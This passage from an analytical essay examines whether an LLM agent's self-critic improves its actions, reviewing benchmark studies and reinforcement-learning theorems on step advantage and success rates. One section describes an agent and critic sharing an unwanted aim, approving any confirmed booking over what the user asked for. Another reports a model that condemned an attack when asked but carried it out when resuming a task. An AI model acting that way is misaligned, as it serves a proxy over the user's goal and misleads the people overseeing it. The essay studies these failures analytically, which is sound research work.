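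Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex grade-school mathematics problems and kept each model's wrong solutions. The models then judged these solutions, tried to correct them, and tried again with a hint about where the error was, taken from the model's own attempt to locate it.

| Model | First-attempt accuracy (%) | Wrong solutions | Detected (%) | Corrected (%) | Corrected with hint (%) |
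|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 |

A model's ability to detect its errors did not match its ability to correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its wrong solutions but repaired only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku repaired more than it had recognised as wrong, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model has not noticed the error. The hints hurt both models' results, as one would expect if the models located their errors badly. DeepSeek-Chat, however, corrected eight solutions with hints and five without, although Li writes that hints hurt every model.

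The detection figures don't measure how often the models would reject correct solutions, because the models judged only incorrect ones. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% could reflect an ability to recognize errors or a general tendency to call solutions incorrect, and distinguishing the two would require testing it on correct solutions as well.

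Based on the correction rates, Li proposes the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but deeper ones that are harder for them to correct. A shallow error is a slip in arithmetic, while a deep one is a misreading of the problem or a flaw in the logic. A model that misread the problem once may well misread it again. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

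The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, which is the kind of judgement in doubt. Claude 3 Haiku's results don't fit the idea, because it classified 63% of its errors as deep, against 38% for GPT-3.5, yet corrected a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did.

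Newer results are mixed too. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was by far the strongest of five models on a set of hard reasoning tasks. It corrected about 9% of its wrong answers to open-ended questions, the lowest share of the five, as the hypothesis predicts. But it corrected 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the second-highest, and all of its errors on the logical formulas. A strong model's remaining errors may be harder to correct when checking an answer requires the same understanding as finding it, but apparently not when the model can test the answer against explicit conditions.

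A critic that is bad at locating errors does more harm when it has to write advice than when it only has to choose between actions. A critic choosing among three clicks doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the two it rejects, but written advice about the wrong fault can lead the agent to change something that was fine.

### Rating the wording above the effect

The critic receives a proposed action as text, often with a reason attached, and may rate how sensible the text sounds instead of what the action will do. This differs from the blind spot because it would happen just as much with someone else's proposal, and from poor location because the critic doesn't detect any problem.

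The closest evidence comes from the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5, which began with almost the same accuracy on grade-school mathematics (75.9%) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (75.8%). After the model reviewed its answers once, its accuracy was 75.1% in mathematics but only 38.1% on the everyday questions. Unlike the mathematics problems, the everyday questions listed wrong options, and Huang and colleagues point out that these often look relevant. They suggest that the request for a review pushed the model towards one of them.

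A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 responded to any request for a review as if it had been wrong. The wording of the request did affect the results. Llama-2's accuracy on the everyday questions fell from 64.0% to 37.5%, 26.0% or 24.0% after one review, depending on which of three requests was used. The request that led to 24.0% caused the smallest drop in mathematics. With the same three requests, the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, fell from 84.0% to between 74.5% and 81.5%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show a critic the same action with a persuasive description and with a plain one.

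This mistake can easily happen with agents, because critics rely on what agents write about their actions. When Du and colleagues withheld the stated intent, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 79.25% to 25.25%, mostly because it labelled the actions impossible to verify. The same movement could be an unfinished reach, a poor alignment or a failed grasp, depending on its purpose. The drop in accuracy shows that the critic needs the agent's description, but not that a misleading description would lead it to a wrong judgement. Still, a critic that needs the description has little other evidence to use when the description is wrong. In the failed attempt to merge user records described earlier, the critic accepted the agent's check of its result.

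### Preferring its own work

Self-preference is a bias in which a model rates its own output above a better one that it did not produce. This can happen even when the model's output contains no errors.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that current models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In the first round of the series, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. None of the six models Hong tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

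A model might favour its own writing because it recognises the style. It might also do so without knowing who wrote the text, because it judges writing by the same standards it used to write. If a model favours reports that list every finding, it will write one and then mark down a human report that picks out the two findings that matter. Relabelling the authors would fix the first problem but not the second.

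In the booking example, all three clicks come from the same model, so favouring its own work gives none of them a clear advantage. The bias becomes important when the alternative comes from elsewhere, such as a user's correction or another model's proposal. It could also matter in a design like that of LLM-Cave, the cave-searching system, where the critic can replace the agent's move with its own suggestion, which it might overrate.

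A request to revise can make a model too ready to abandon its first answer, even though the same model may favour its own work too much when comparing it with someone else's. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved slightly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern on other tasks.

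### A critic that has gone out of date

The misjudgements described so far can occur from the start, but another kind develops as an agent improves. The agent stops making its old mistakes and makes new ones, so a critic suited to the old mistakes becomes less useful or even misleading. For example, a critic might keep reminding a booking agent to check the date after it has learned to do so, and miss that the agent now picks the wrong branch of the restaurant.

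Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, who are not the group behind LLM-Cave, trained agents with and without a critic. The agent attempted a task, the critic read the attempt and its score and wrote a diagnosis, and the agent tried again. In the full method, both learned from how much the second attempt improved. In a variant, the critic stayed fixed while the agent learned. These are the scores for agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba:

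| Environment | No critic | Fixed critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Web research | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

On the household and science tasks, the agent did worse with a fixed critic than with no critic. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, it again did worse on the science tasks but not on the household tasks.

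To check whether the agent's mistakes changed, Li and colleagues had another model describe the causes of failure early, midway and late in training. The common causes shifted in all four environments. This supports their explanation, but freezing the critic both kept it from adapting as the agent changed and left it without any training in how to criticise. The best evidence that going out of date itself matters comes from the shopping task, where the fixed critic did well early on and fell behind later.

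A critic can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept the model unchanged and repeatedly rewrote the software around it, including its instructions, tools and memory. Their system decided what to change using a rubric, a written list of criteria for good behaviour. On tasks not used in this process, the average success rate was 45.8% with no rubric, 44.4% with a fixed rubric, and 53.7% when the system kept revising the rubric to match current failures.

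The overall gap between using a fixed rubric and using none is small, but the effect varies widely by area. The fixed rubric helped in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics, but it lowered the success rate from 44.0% to 34.0% in office knowledge work and from 65.1% to 57.0% in writing code. The revised rubric beat the fixed one in all five areas, which is stronger evidence that the criteria need to change as the agent does.

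When a model critiques its own actions, training that changes the agent also changes the critic, but the two roles need not improve together. The models described earlier, for example, learned an updated fact but went on accepting the old answer as correct. An agent can also learn to avoid a mistake without getting better at spotting the one that replaces it, and the critic's prompt stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

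### When agent and critic share an unwanted aim

In every case so far, the critic tries to judge whether an action serves the user's goal and gets it wrong. A critic can also predict an action's effects correctly and approve it because they serve another aim that the critic shares with the agent.

Suppose training had rewarded the booking agent for every confirmed reservation, whether or not the date was right. In the invented numbers used earlier, clicking "Find a table" with the wrong date showing has a 0.40 chance of leading to the booking the user asked for, compared with 0.80 for opening the date menu. But the chance of leading to some confirmed reservation might be 0.95 for "Find a table" and 0.85 for the date menu. An agent that has learned to aim for any confirmed reservation tends to propose "Find a table". A critic with the same aim estimates both chances correctly and also picks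 "Find a table".

When a critic has the wrong aim, more accurate judgement makes the problem worse because the critic more reliably chooses the action that best serves that aim. A careless critic would sometimes choose the date menu by accident. The remedies for the other misjudgements don't help either. Adding "Wait" prompts the model to look for an overlooked error, but there is no error by the standard it is using.

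An agent and a critic can share an aim even when they are separate models. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which trains both on one external reward. If that reward is biased or incomplete, the critic may learn its flaws, and so may the agent. The risk is greater when a model critiques itself, because any change training makes to the agent's aims also changes the critic's.

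However, a critic with the same weights as the agent may still disagree with it. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, Mythos 5 mostly condemned an attack when asked about it in a separate prompt, but carried out the attack when it resumed the task. An aim that shows up in a model's actions may or may not govern its verdicts, so this needs to be tested for each model and task. The test has to compare the verdicts with something that reflects what the user wanted, such as the date on the reservation. Agreement between the critic and the agent isn't enough, because a shared aim would also produce it, and another critic from the same training may have that aim too.

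## Evidence that self-critique improves steps on average

A self-critic that often misjudges actions can still be useful. The argument's third premise requires only that replacing the actions the critic rejects improves the agent's steps on average.

To test this directly, researchers have to run the agent to the end many times after both the original action and its replacement. On the invented restaurant page, where the date menu leads to success 80% of the time and scrolling down 70%, they would need about 140 full booking attempts after each action to tell the two apart reliably.

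Most studies therefore use easier measures. A few ask the critic to score the replacement step, but most count completed tasks, which is much better evidence. If an agent succeeds more often with a critic than without one, its steps must have had a positive total advantage on average. But a higher success rate doesn't show that the critic's judgement was the cause, because the agent may also have had more computation, a second try, or information about how earlier attempts ended.

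### Learning from rankings and outcomes

The booking agent that Putta and colleagues described in August 2024 is an early example of a model learning from its own rankings. It started as Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which completed 18.6% of the OpenTable bookings. Training on 600 successful attempts raised this to 67.2%. Only then did self-ranking come in, as part of a longer procedure:

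1. On each page, the agent proposes several actions. A frozen copy of the base model ranks them.
2. The software chooses one action to try. The ranking guides this choice, along with a rule that favours actions that have worked well or have had few tries.
3. The agent continues to the end of the booking. The result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, enters a running average for every action along the way. Many repetitions build up a tree of partly explored attempts, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.
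4. The software gives each action an estimated value that combines its average result with its place in the ranking.
5. When two actions tried on the same page have clearly different values, they form a pair, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

The fourth step uses the formula

Q = α · Q̃ + (1 − α) · Q̂,

where Q̃ is the average result, Q̂ is the value implied by the ranking, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5 and that the ranking gives 1 to the top action and 0.5 to the next. The date menu has led to success in three of four tries (0.75), and "Find a table" in one of two (0.50). If the model ranks the date menu first, the combined values are 0.875 and 0.50, and the pair teaches the right lesson. If it ranks "Find a table" first, the values are 0.625 for the date menu and 0.75 for "Find a table". The mistaken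 ranking then outweighs the results, and training favours the wrong click.

Putta and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that this kind of training reaches the best policy for its objective if the pairs reflect the optimal action values. To apply the theorem, they interpret the model's ranking as coming from an implicit value function. This assumes the model ranks actions well, which they check only by seeing whether the trained agent does better.

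| Training | Successful bookings (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6 |
| Imitating 600 successful attempts | 67.2 |
| Then comparing whole attempts by outcome | 71.8 |
| Then tree search, valued by outcomes only | 75.2 |
| Then tree search, valued by outcomes and self-ranking | 81.7 |

The last three versions all started from the model that had reached 67.2%. The relevant comparison for self-critique is between 75.2% and 81.7%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. About three-quarters of the total rise from 18.6% to 81.7% came from imitating successful attempts, before the model had ranked anything.

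The 6.5-point difference could be due to chance. Each version would need about 300 test bookings to make that unlikely, and Putta and colleagues don't state how many they used. The success rates also depend on GPT-4-V, an OpenAI model that can read images. It used the final screen and the list of actions to judge whether the date, time, party size and contact details were right and whether the agent had completed the reservation. Training used GPT-4-V's verdicts too, so the agent could have learned to make bookings that GPT-4-V wrongly accepted. This probably affects the comparison less than the absolute figures, since both versions trained on those verdicts.

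The gain was far smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the agent used a different base model. The full method beat outcome-only training by 0.9 points, or about ten more purchases across 1,087 test tasks, which is well within the range of chance. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to the tasks being short. A purchase took 6.8 steps on average, about half as many as a booking, and in a short task the final result may be enough to identify the faulty step. If so, self-ranking is most useful when it is hard to judge single steps from the outcome, which is also when its mistakes are hardest to notice.

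The experiment measured the final success of a trained agent working without a critic. The results show that the rankings were useful for training when combined with real outcomes. The experiment didn't measure how often the top-ranked action was the best one, or how useful the rankings would have been alone.

### Rewinding a bad step

Gao and colleagues published a more direct form of self-critique in April 2026. They intervene early because bad steps lead to more bad steps. A vague search query returns irrelevant documents, the agent reads them, and its next query is worse. To support this, they gave two models a worse search engine. Both answered fewer questions correctly, and the weaker model's accuracy fell more. This is consistent with errors building up, but a worse search engine would lower accuracy even if they didn't.

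Their critic scores each action after seeing its result, and the agent retries any step that scores 3 or less out of 10. The critic may also suggest an action for the retry. The agent then continues from the new action, which the critic doesn't score.

During training, half of the attempts at each task used the critic and half did not. The model learned from replacement actions only in attempts that succeeded, so its training also depended on outcomes. The finished agent did not use a critic.

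The critic differed between the two kinds of task. For household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home, the model was its own critic. The table compares this method with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method given about the same amount of computation.

| Model | Training | Familiar settings (%) | New settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 11.07 | 12.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 18.69 | 24.12 |
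| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO with self-critic | 20.35 | 23.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 44.22 | 47.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 45.23 | 53.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO with self-critic | 51.43 | 55.22 |

The self-critic version trailed DAPO in one case, the smaller model in new settings, by 0.79 points, or about one task out of 134. The smaller model's gain in familiar settings was about two tasks out of 120, so the self-critic made almost no difference for this model. The larger model gained more in familiar settings, 6.2 points. It did better still, at 57.14% and 58.95%, when it simply imitated the successful attempts collected with the critic's help.

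For questions that required searching the web, the critic was DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model than the agent, so these results provide little evidence about self-critique. The method beat DAPO on all five sets of questions, by 2.8 to 5.9 points. On GAIA, a set of difficult questions for AI assistants, it scored 13.79%, below the 14.98% scored by a model that had only imitated the stronger model's correct attempts.

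The most revealing result from the search tasks is what happened when the critic stepped in more often. Gao and colleagues trained another version with about twice as many rewound actions:

| Question set | DAPO, no critic (%) | With critic (%) | With about twice the rewinding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 70.83 | 73.87 | 65.87 |
| MuSiQue | 23.60 | 29.52 | 19.11 |
| Frames | 43.59 | 46.42 | 40.13 |
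| GAIA | 10.10 | 13.79 | 10.10 |
| WebwalkerQA | 19.51 | 23.01 | 20.16 |

Accuracy fell on all five sets, and on three of them the agent did worse than with no critic. Gao and colleagues explain that the extra rewinding replaced adequate actions with poorer ones. So even with a stronger model as critic, whether replacement improves the average step depends on which steps the critic replaces. Actions with very low scores seem easier to improve on than those with middling scores.

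### The largest gain, and what may explain it

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues left the agent untrained and used the critic during the test. Qwen3-8B completed 47.07% of the household tasks in new settings without a critic and 69.21% with itself as critic. That is about 30 more tasks out of 134, far too many to be chance. On Frames, accuracy rose from 31.92% to 38.83%. Stronger critics did no better on the household tasks, where the agent completed 64.19% with a larger Qwen model as critic and 64.55% with DeepSeek-V3.

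This is the study's strongest evidence for the third premise. An agent with a critic writes more text, so each attempt at a household task by the 8-billion-parameter model used about as much computation as 2.5 ordinary attempts. To account for this, Gao and colleagues gave the ordinary agent extra attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The agent with the critic still solved more tasks, and it needed roughly half the computation to solve the same share.

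Besides computation, the agent has the advantage of seeing the results of actions that are then undone. Suppose it is looking for a potato and opens an empty cabinet. The critic gives the action a low score and explains that the cabinet is empty. The software then rewinds, and the agent looks elsewhere, having learned what was in the cabinet without using one of its 50 steps. An agent that had to judge the action in advance would not have this information. Researchers could separate the value of the critic's judgement from the value of this information by rewinding steps at random, showing the agent what had happened, and measuring how much of the gain remained.

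The same study also tried to measure step quality. Gao and colleagues took actions that the critic had scored below 5, had the agent replace them, and had the same critic score the replacements. Most scores rose, but by less where the original score was higher. However, the agent had read the critic's criticism, and perhaps its suggested action, before choosing the replacement, so a higher score shows that the agent took the critic's advice, which may have been wrong.

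Some of the rise would probably have appeared even if the agent had repeated its original actions. Suppose a critic gives a certain kind of action a 3 half the time and a 7 the other half. If researchers collect only the actions that scored 3 and have the critic score them again, the average will rise to 5, although the actions are the same. This effect, called regression to the mean, should be smaller for actions whose first score was closer to the average.

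Gao and colleagues acknowledge that making the agent reconsider a good action can confuse it, and they adjust the threshold to the task and the critic. They suggest that hierarchical critics might make up for the lack of a guarantee, but they don't include any in their experiments.

### Training a model to compare actions

The critics in these systems relied on the model's existing ability to judge. Two groups trained that ability in 2026, and their results also show how good it was before training.

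In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with recordings of experts completing tasks. At each step, they paired the expert's action with a different one proposed by the untrained model. They showed the model both actions in random order, had it reason about them and pick one, and rewarded it for picking the expert's. They then trained it to imitate the expert in the ordinary way, followed in some versions by reinforcement learning.

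On 400 new pairs of actions from ALFWorld, the untrained Qwen3-8B picked the expert's action 45.0% of the time. That is about what guessing would give, although some answers may have named neither action. After training, it picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time.

The 45.0% is hard to reconcile with the large gain that Gao and colleagues found using the same model in the same simulated home, but differences between the two tests may explain it. The critic in the rewinding system had already seen what each action did and only had to find the worst ones. Liu and colleagues asked the model to choose between two actions before either had happened, and some pairs may have been close in quality. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the 22-point gain came from seeing results and being able to go back, and less from the model's ability to judge an action in advance, which is all the critic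 in the booking example can do.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily a bad argument could sway the model. They inserted a plausible but wrong case for the weaker action, as if the model had written it, and asked for a final choice. The untrained model followed the argument 81.75% of the time and picked the expert's action 2.25% of the time. The trained model followed the argument 28.25% of the time. This supports the earlier suspicion that a critic may respond more to how an action is described than to what it will do. However, presenting the argument as the model's own reasoning may have made it harder to resist.

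The training also improved the agent's choices. After practising only comparisons, Qwen3-8B completed 62.14% of familiar household tasks, up from 50.00%, although results varied widely between runs. Adding imitation training afterwards raised the rate to 89.76%, compared with 84.76% for a model that spent the same number of training rounds on imitation alone. On simulated science experiments, the combined training scored 32.85 out of 100, and imitation alone scored 22.01.

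These results measure agreement with an expert and final success, not the true advantage of each step. Liu and colleagues assume that the expert's action is better, which is reasonable on average but not in every pair. If a potato could be in either of two cabinets, opening the one that the expert happened to open isn't necessarily a better step. The trained agent also never compared actions during a test, so its success shows that practice in judging actions can improve how an agent chooses them, but not what would happen if the agent used its new judgement to overrule itself.

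In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to attempt tasks and to critique its attempts. When an attempt failed, the model wrote advice as the critic, then tried again from the start with that advice in its input. The critic's reward depended on the next attempt. On household tasks, the reward was 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, so advice that sounded sensible but didn't lead to success received no reward.

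During training, the share of critiques that were followed by a successful retry rose from about 26% to about 60%. The agent's own success rate also rose, from around 40% to above 90%, so some of those retries might have succeeded regardless of the advice. Holding the trained agent fixed and changing only the critic gives a fairer comparison. That agent completed 90.5% of the household tasks on its first attempt and 95.0% when it could retry with advice from its own critic. With advice from Qwen3-32B, an untrained model four times the size, it completed 94.5%, and those critiques were more than nine times as long.

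A second attempt can only add successes here, because the environment had already reported that the first one failed. The critic never had to decide whether anything was wrong, as the booking agent's critic does on every page. Lin and colleagues measured whether advice about a whole attempt helped the next one, not whether any particular step improved.

### Measuring the steps themselves

The experiments by Bhandari and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of choosing between actions. Their critic picks from a list of proposed actions before any of them runs. The agent cannot preview the results or backtrack, and neither model receives further training. When the pass rate rises under these conditions, the critic's choices are the likely cause.

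However, the critics were much stronger than the agents. On their own, the two critics pass about 88% and 82% of the terminal tasks, while the two agents pass about 47% and 73%. Stronger critics can supply knowledge that the agents lack, so the experiments show that choosing among an agent's proposals can improve its steps, but not that the agent could make those choices itself. Results with two proposals per step were about the same as with one, and the gains appeared with four and eight.

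Few researchers have examined single steps directly. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the actions that models choose in matching situations before and after training. GRPO, a widely used method that rewards whole attempts, did not consistently improve single actions and sometimes made them worse. A method that gives credit to individual steps improved single actions in FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, but had no consistent effect on programming tasks, where the same situation rarely occurs twice and credit is harder to assign.

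None of these models used a self-critic, but the finding affects how to interpret studies of models that did. A trained agent can succeed more often because it chooses better in the situations it now reaches, while choosing no better in situations sampled from elsewhere. A claim that steps are better on average therefore means little unless researchers say which situations they averaged over.

*From Uncertainty to Action* comes closest to the direct test. It reports about 82,000 re-runs of 1,864 recorded attempts by two agents. Each re-run repeated an attempt up to some step, inserted one piece of advice or help, and let the agent finish. The change in the final score estimates how much intervening at that step helped. This estimate is based on what happened in the task rather than a critic's opinion, but it is not quite the advantage of a replacement action, because the help can also affect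 every later step.

The re-runs show how well a model's judgement of its own steps predicts the benefit of stepping in. One signal in the study was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own step was right. In failed attempts on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the step the model doubted most was the best place to step in more often than a randomly chosen step. This held for both agents and all four kinds of help. But the order of the remaining steps was only weakly related to the measured benefit. For advice based on common past failures, the typical rank correlation was only 0.15, though this was the highest of the 14 signals tested. Chance variation between re-runs would lower the figure somewhat, so the true relation may be stronger. Even so, a critic that relied on this signal would often step in at the wrong place.

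## Why better steps on average do not guarantee success

The last premise in the argument for trusting a self-critic is that an agent succeeds more often if its steps, such as the clicks in a booking, improve on average. Two theorems from reinforcement learning show when this is true. Both compare an old policy (here, the agent without its critic) with a new one (the agent with its critic), and both measure steps by their true value under the old policy.

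### Two theorems about better steps

The policy improvement theorem compares the two policies in each situation separately. Suppose that, in every situation s, the new policy π′ chooses actions that are on average at least as good as the old policy's:

Σ π′(a|s) Q(s,a) ≥ V(s) for every s.

Suppose that, in every situation, letting the new policy choose the next action and the old policy choose the rest doesn't lower the chance of success. Then using the new policy throughout is at least as likely to succeed as using the old one, from every situation. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives a short proof that extends the change one step at a time. Let the new policy choose the next two actions instead of one. The assumption also holds in whatever situation the agent reaches after the first action, so the chance of success still doesn't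 fall. Repeating this step until the end of the task gives every choice to the new policy.

Always taking the action with the highest Q, the classical example, meets this condition because the best action is never worse than the average one. A critic can meet it without finding the best action, as long as its choices are no worse than the agent's own average in every situation. If they are worse on even one page, the guarantee no longer holds.

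The performance difference lemma covers critics that help in some situations and hurt in others. If J is a policy's overall success rate, then

J(π′) − J(π) = the expected sum of A(s,a) over all the steps of an attempt by the new policy.

Here A is still the advantage under the old policy. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves the lemma for tasks in which later rewards count for less. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for language-model agents that receive a single reward at the end, which is the case here.

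It holds because of how the ch, at each point in the new policy's attempt, that the old policy would succeed from there adds up. In an invented booking, this chance starts at 0.66, rises to 0.80 when the agent opens the date menu, falls to 0.75 after a poor click, and reaches 1 when the booking goes through. The changes are +0.14, −0.05 and +0.25, which add up to 0.34, or 1 − 0.66. In any attempt, the values in between cancel, so the changes add up to the result minus the starting value. Over many attempts, the average result is the new policy's success rate, and the average starting value is the old policy's success rate. The average change after taking action a in situation s is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the advantage.

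The lemma also shows that Q stays useful when a critic intervenes at every step. Q assumes that the old policy makes all the remaining choices, but the old policy's values still give the right total if researchers apply them to every step the new policy takes.

If the true advantages add up to more than zero over the situations that the new agent reaches, its success rate rises by exactly that sum, so the premise is correct in this sense. But researchers rarely have those numbers. They may instead have advantages measured over recordings of the old agent, a count of correct steps, or the critic's own scores, and any of these can rise while the success rate falls.

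### Better in the old situations, worse in the new ones

Suppose the booking agent can look for a restaurant with the search box or the map. Without a critic, it uses the search box 90% of the time and the map 10% of the time, and it succeeds half the time with either. The critic improves the agent's later choices after it uses the search box but worsens them after it uses the map. The critic also ranks the map above the search box, so the agent now always uses the map.

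| Situation | Share of old attempts | Share of new attempts | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (search box) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Y (map) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A researcher who tests the critic's second-step choices in the situations the old agent reached will find an average improvement of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07. But the success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because the new agent never reaches X, where the critic helps.

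Under the old policy, both routes led to success half the time, so both first steps had an advantage of zero and choosing the map was not a mistake. The harm comes from combining a harmless preference for the map with poor judgement in a place the old agent seldom went. If the critic had not changed the first step, the success rate would have risen to 0.57, and if it had favoured the search box, to 0.6. The policy improvement theorem does not apply here because its condition fails in Y.

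Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". When the new policy differs only slightly from the old one, it visits nearly the same situations, and an average over the old visits is a good guide. Ren and colleagues calculate how quickly that guide becomes unreliable. Let S be the expected sum of advantages when the new policy chooses the actions but the old policy determines the situations. Let α be the largest amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others in any one situation, and let M be the largest size an advantage can have. For a task of H steps,

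J(π′) − J(π) ≥ S − 2M · H(H − 1) · α².

The penalty comes from two limits. After t steps, the two policies' chances of being in the various situations can differ by at most tα. In any situation, the new policy's average advantage must lie between −2Mα and 2Mα. The formula is the product of these two limits, doubled because of how the difference in situations is measured, and summed over the steps.

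For a booking of 14 steps in which no action changes the chance of success by more than 0.5, the penalty is 182α², where α is the share of the probability that the critic moves. A critic that moves 1% could lose at most 0.018 to the change in situations, which a modest improvement would offset. A critic that moves 5% could lose up to 0.455.

A critic that picks from eight proposals usually changes far more than that. If the agent proposes an action half the time, eight independent proposals will include it 99.6% of the time, so a critic that ranks it highest can raise its probability from 0.5 to almost 1. That gives an α of about 0.5 and a penalty of about 45, which is meaningless for a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. Such a critic may do no damage, but measurements taken in the old agent's situations can't rule damage out unless the critic intervenes so rarely that the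 agent's behaviour stays close to the old policy.

### One bad step among ten

The success rate can also fall when the agent faces the same steps in the same order. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. A critic raises the agent's accuracy to 99% on nine of the steps but lowers it to 60% on the other. Average accuracy per step rises slightly, from 95% to 95.1%, but the probability of completing the task falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.60 = 0.548.

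The chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, so their average is a poor guide to it. The nine better steps make success about 1.45 times as likely, but the worse step multiplies it by only 0.63. The critic would have broken even if the weak step had succeeded about 65.5% of the time. For any given average, the product is highest when all the steps are equally reliable, so a critic that helps unevenly loses some of its benefit, and may lose all of it.

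This is consistent with the performance difference lemma, because the share of correct steps differs from the advantage. If the weak step comes last, the nine improvements contribute +0.269 to the sum of advantages and the last step contributes −0.320. The total is −0.051, exactly the fall in success. The last step has so much weight because a mistake there ruins an attempt that would probably have succeeded.

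Mistakes in real tasks are usually easier to recover from, since an agent can often notice a wrong date and change it. The example applies best to steps that the agent can't undo or is unlikely to check again. In one of the terminal tasks that Bhandari and colleagues used, the agent had to divide a large data set into folders with at most 30 items each. In three of four attempts without a critic, the agent put 330 items into one folder and submitted the result. That mistake would have failed the task even if every other command had been correct.

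Some evidence suggests that critics are uneven in this way. Kang and colleagues trained TMAX-9B, a small open model built for terminal work, to imitate the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. They had both models rank the same sets of eight proposed actions. The two agreed on the best action 68.1% of the time in the first four steps of an attempt, but only 54.1% of the time in steps 17 to 32. This drop may not mean that TMAX-9B's judgement got worse, since the stronger model can also be wrong and the later options may be closer in quality. But if the weaker critic does get worse as an attempt goes on, a good average over all steps could hide poor judgement near the end, when the agent has the most work to lose.

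### How much a small error can cost

Perhaps the critics in these examples are just bad, and an accurate one would be safe. To test this, suppose the critic estimates every action value to within e of the truth and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Call the chosen action b, and let a be any other action available. At worst, the critic overestimates b by e and underestimates a by e. Since b still had the higher estimate,

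Q(s,b) ≥ Q(s,a) − 2e.

The action b is at most 2e worse than any action the old policy might have taken, so it is also at most 2e worse than their average, which is V(s). The advantage of b is therefore at least −2e. By the performance difference lemma, the success rate over H steps can fall by at most 2eH. The same limit applies when the critic chooses from a list of the agent's own proposals, because its pick is at most 2e worse than the average proposal.

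If the critic's error is at most 0.02 and the task takes 15 steps, the limit is 2 × 0.02 × 15 = 0.6. An agent that would have succeeded 60% of the time could end up never succeeding, even though its critic was never wrong by more than two percentage points. Kakade and Langford quote an older result of the same form for critics that estimate the value of situations. That result uses a discount on later rewards instead of the number of steps.

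This worst case is unlikely, because it requires every step to have an alternative that is worse by almost 0.04, and the critic to overrate that alternative and underrate the better action by nearly 0.02 each. The chance of success then falls from 0.60 to 0.56, then to 0.52, and eventually to zero. When the best action leads by more than 0.04, the same critic always picks it. On the restaurant page, where the three actions are worth 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, it would pick the date menu. An accurate critic will probably help more in such clear cases than it hurts in close ones, but accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a task may contain many close choices and few clear ones.

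An error of 0.02 is also a very demanding standard. Researchers would need about 2,400 full attempts to estimate the value of a single action that closely from outcomes when the true chance of success is near one half. No critic described here comes with evidence of similar precision. With a more realistic error of 0.1, the limit for a 15-step task is 3, which rules out nothing.

### Why the critic's own scores prove nothing

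Researchers could avoid running thousands of attempts by using the critic's own scores to check whether the steps have improved, comparing the scores of the actions it chose with those of all the proposals. But the chosen actions will score higher because the critic chooses by score, even if its choices make no difference to the outcome.

Suppose the agent proposes eight actions that are all worth exactly 0.66, and each of the critic's scores contains a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic picks the action with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error because the actions are equally good. For eight normally distributed errors, the largest averages 0.142, so the chosen action appears to be worth about 0.80 when it is worth 0.66. Over a 14-step booking, these apparent gains add up to about 2, an impossible increase in a probability,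 while the true gain is zero.

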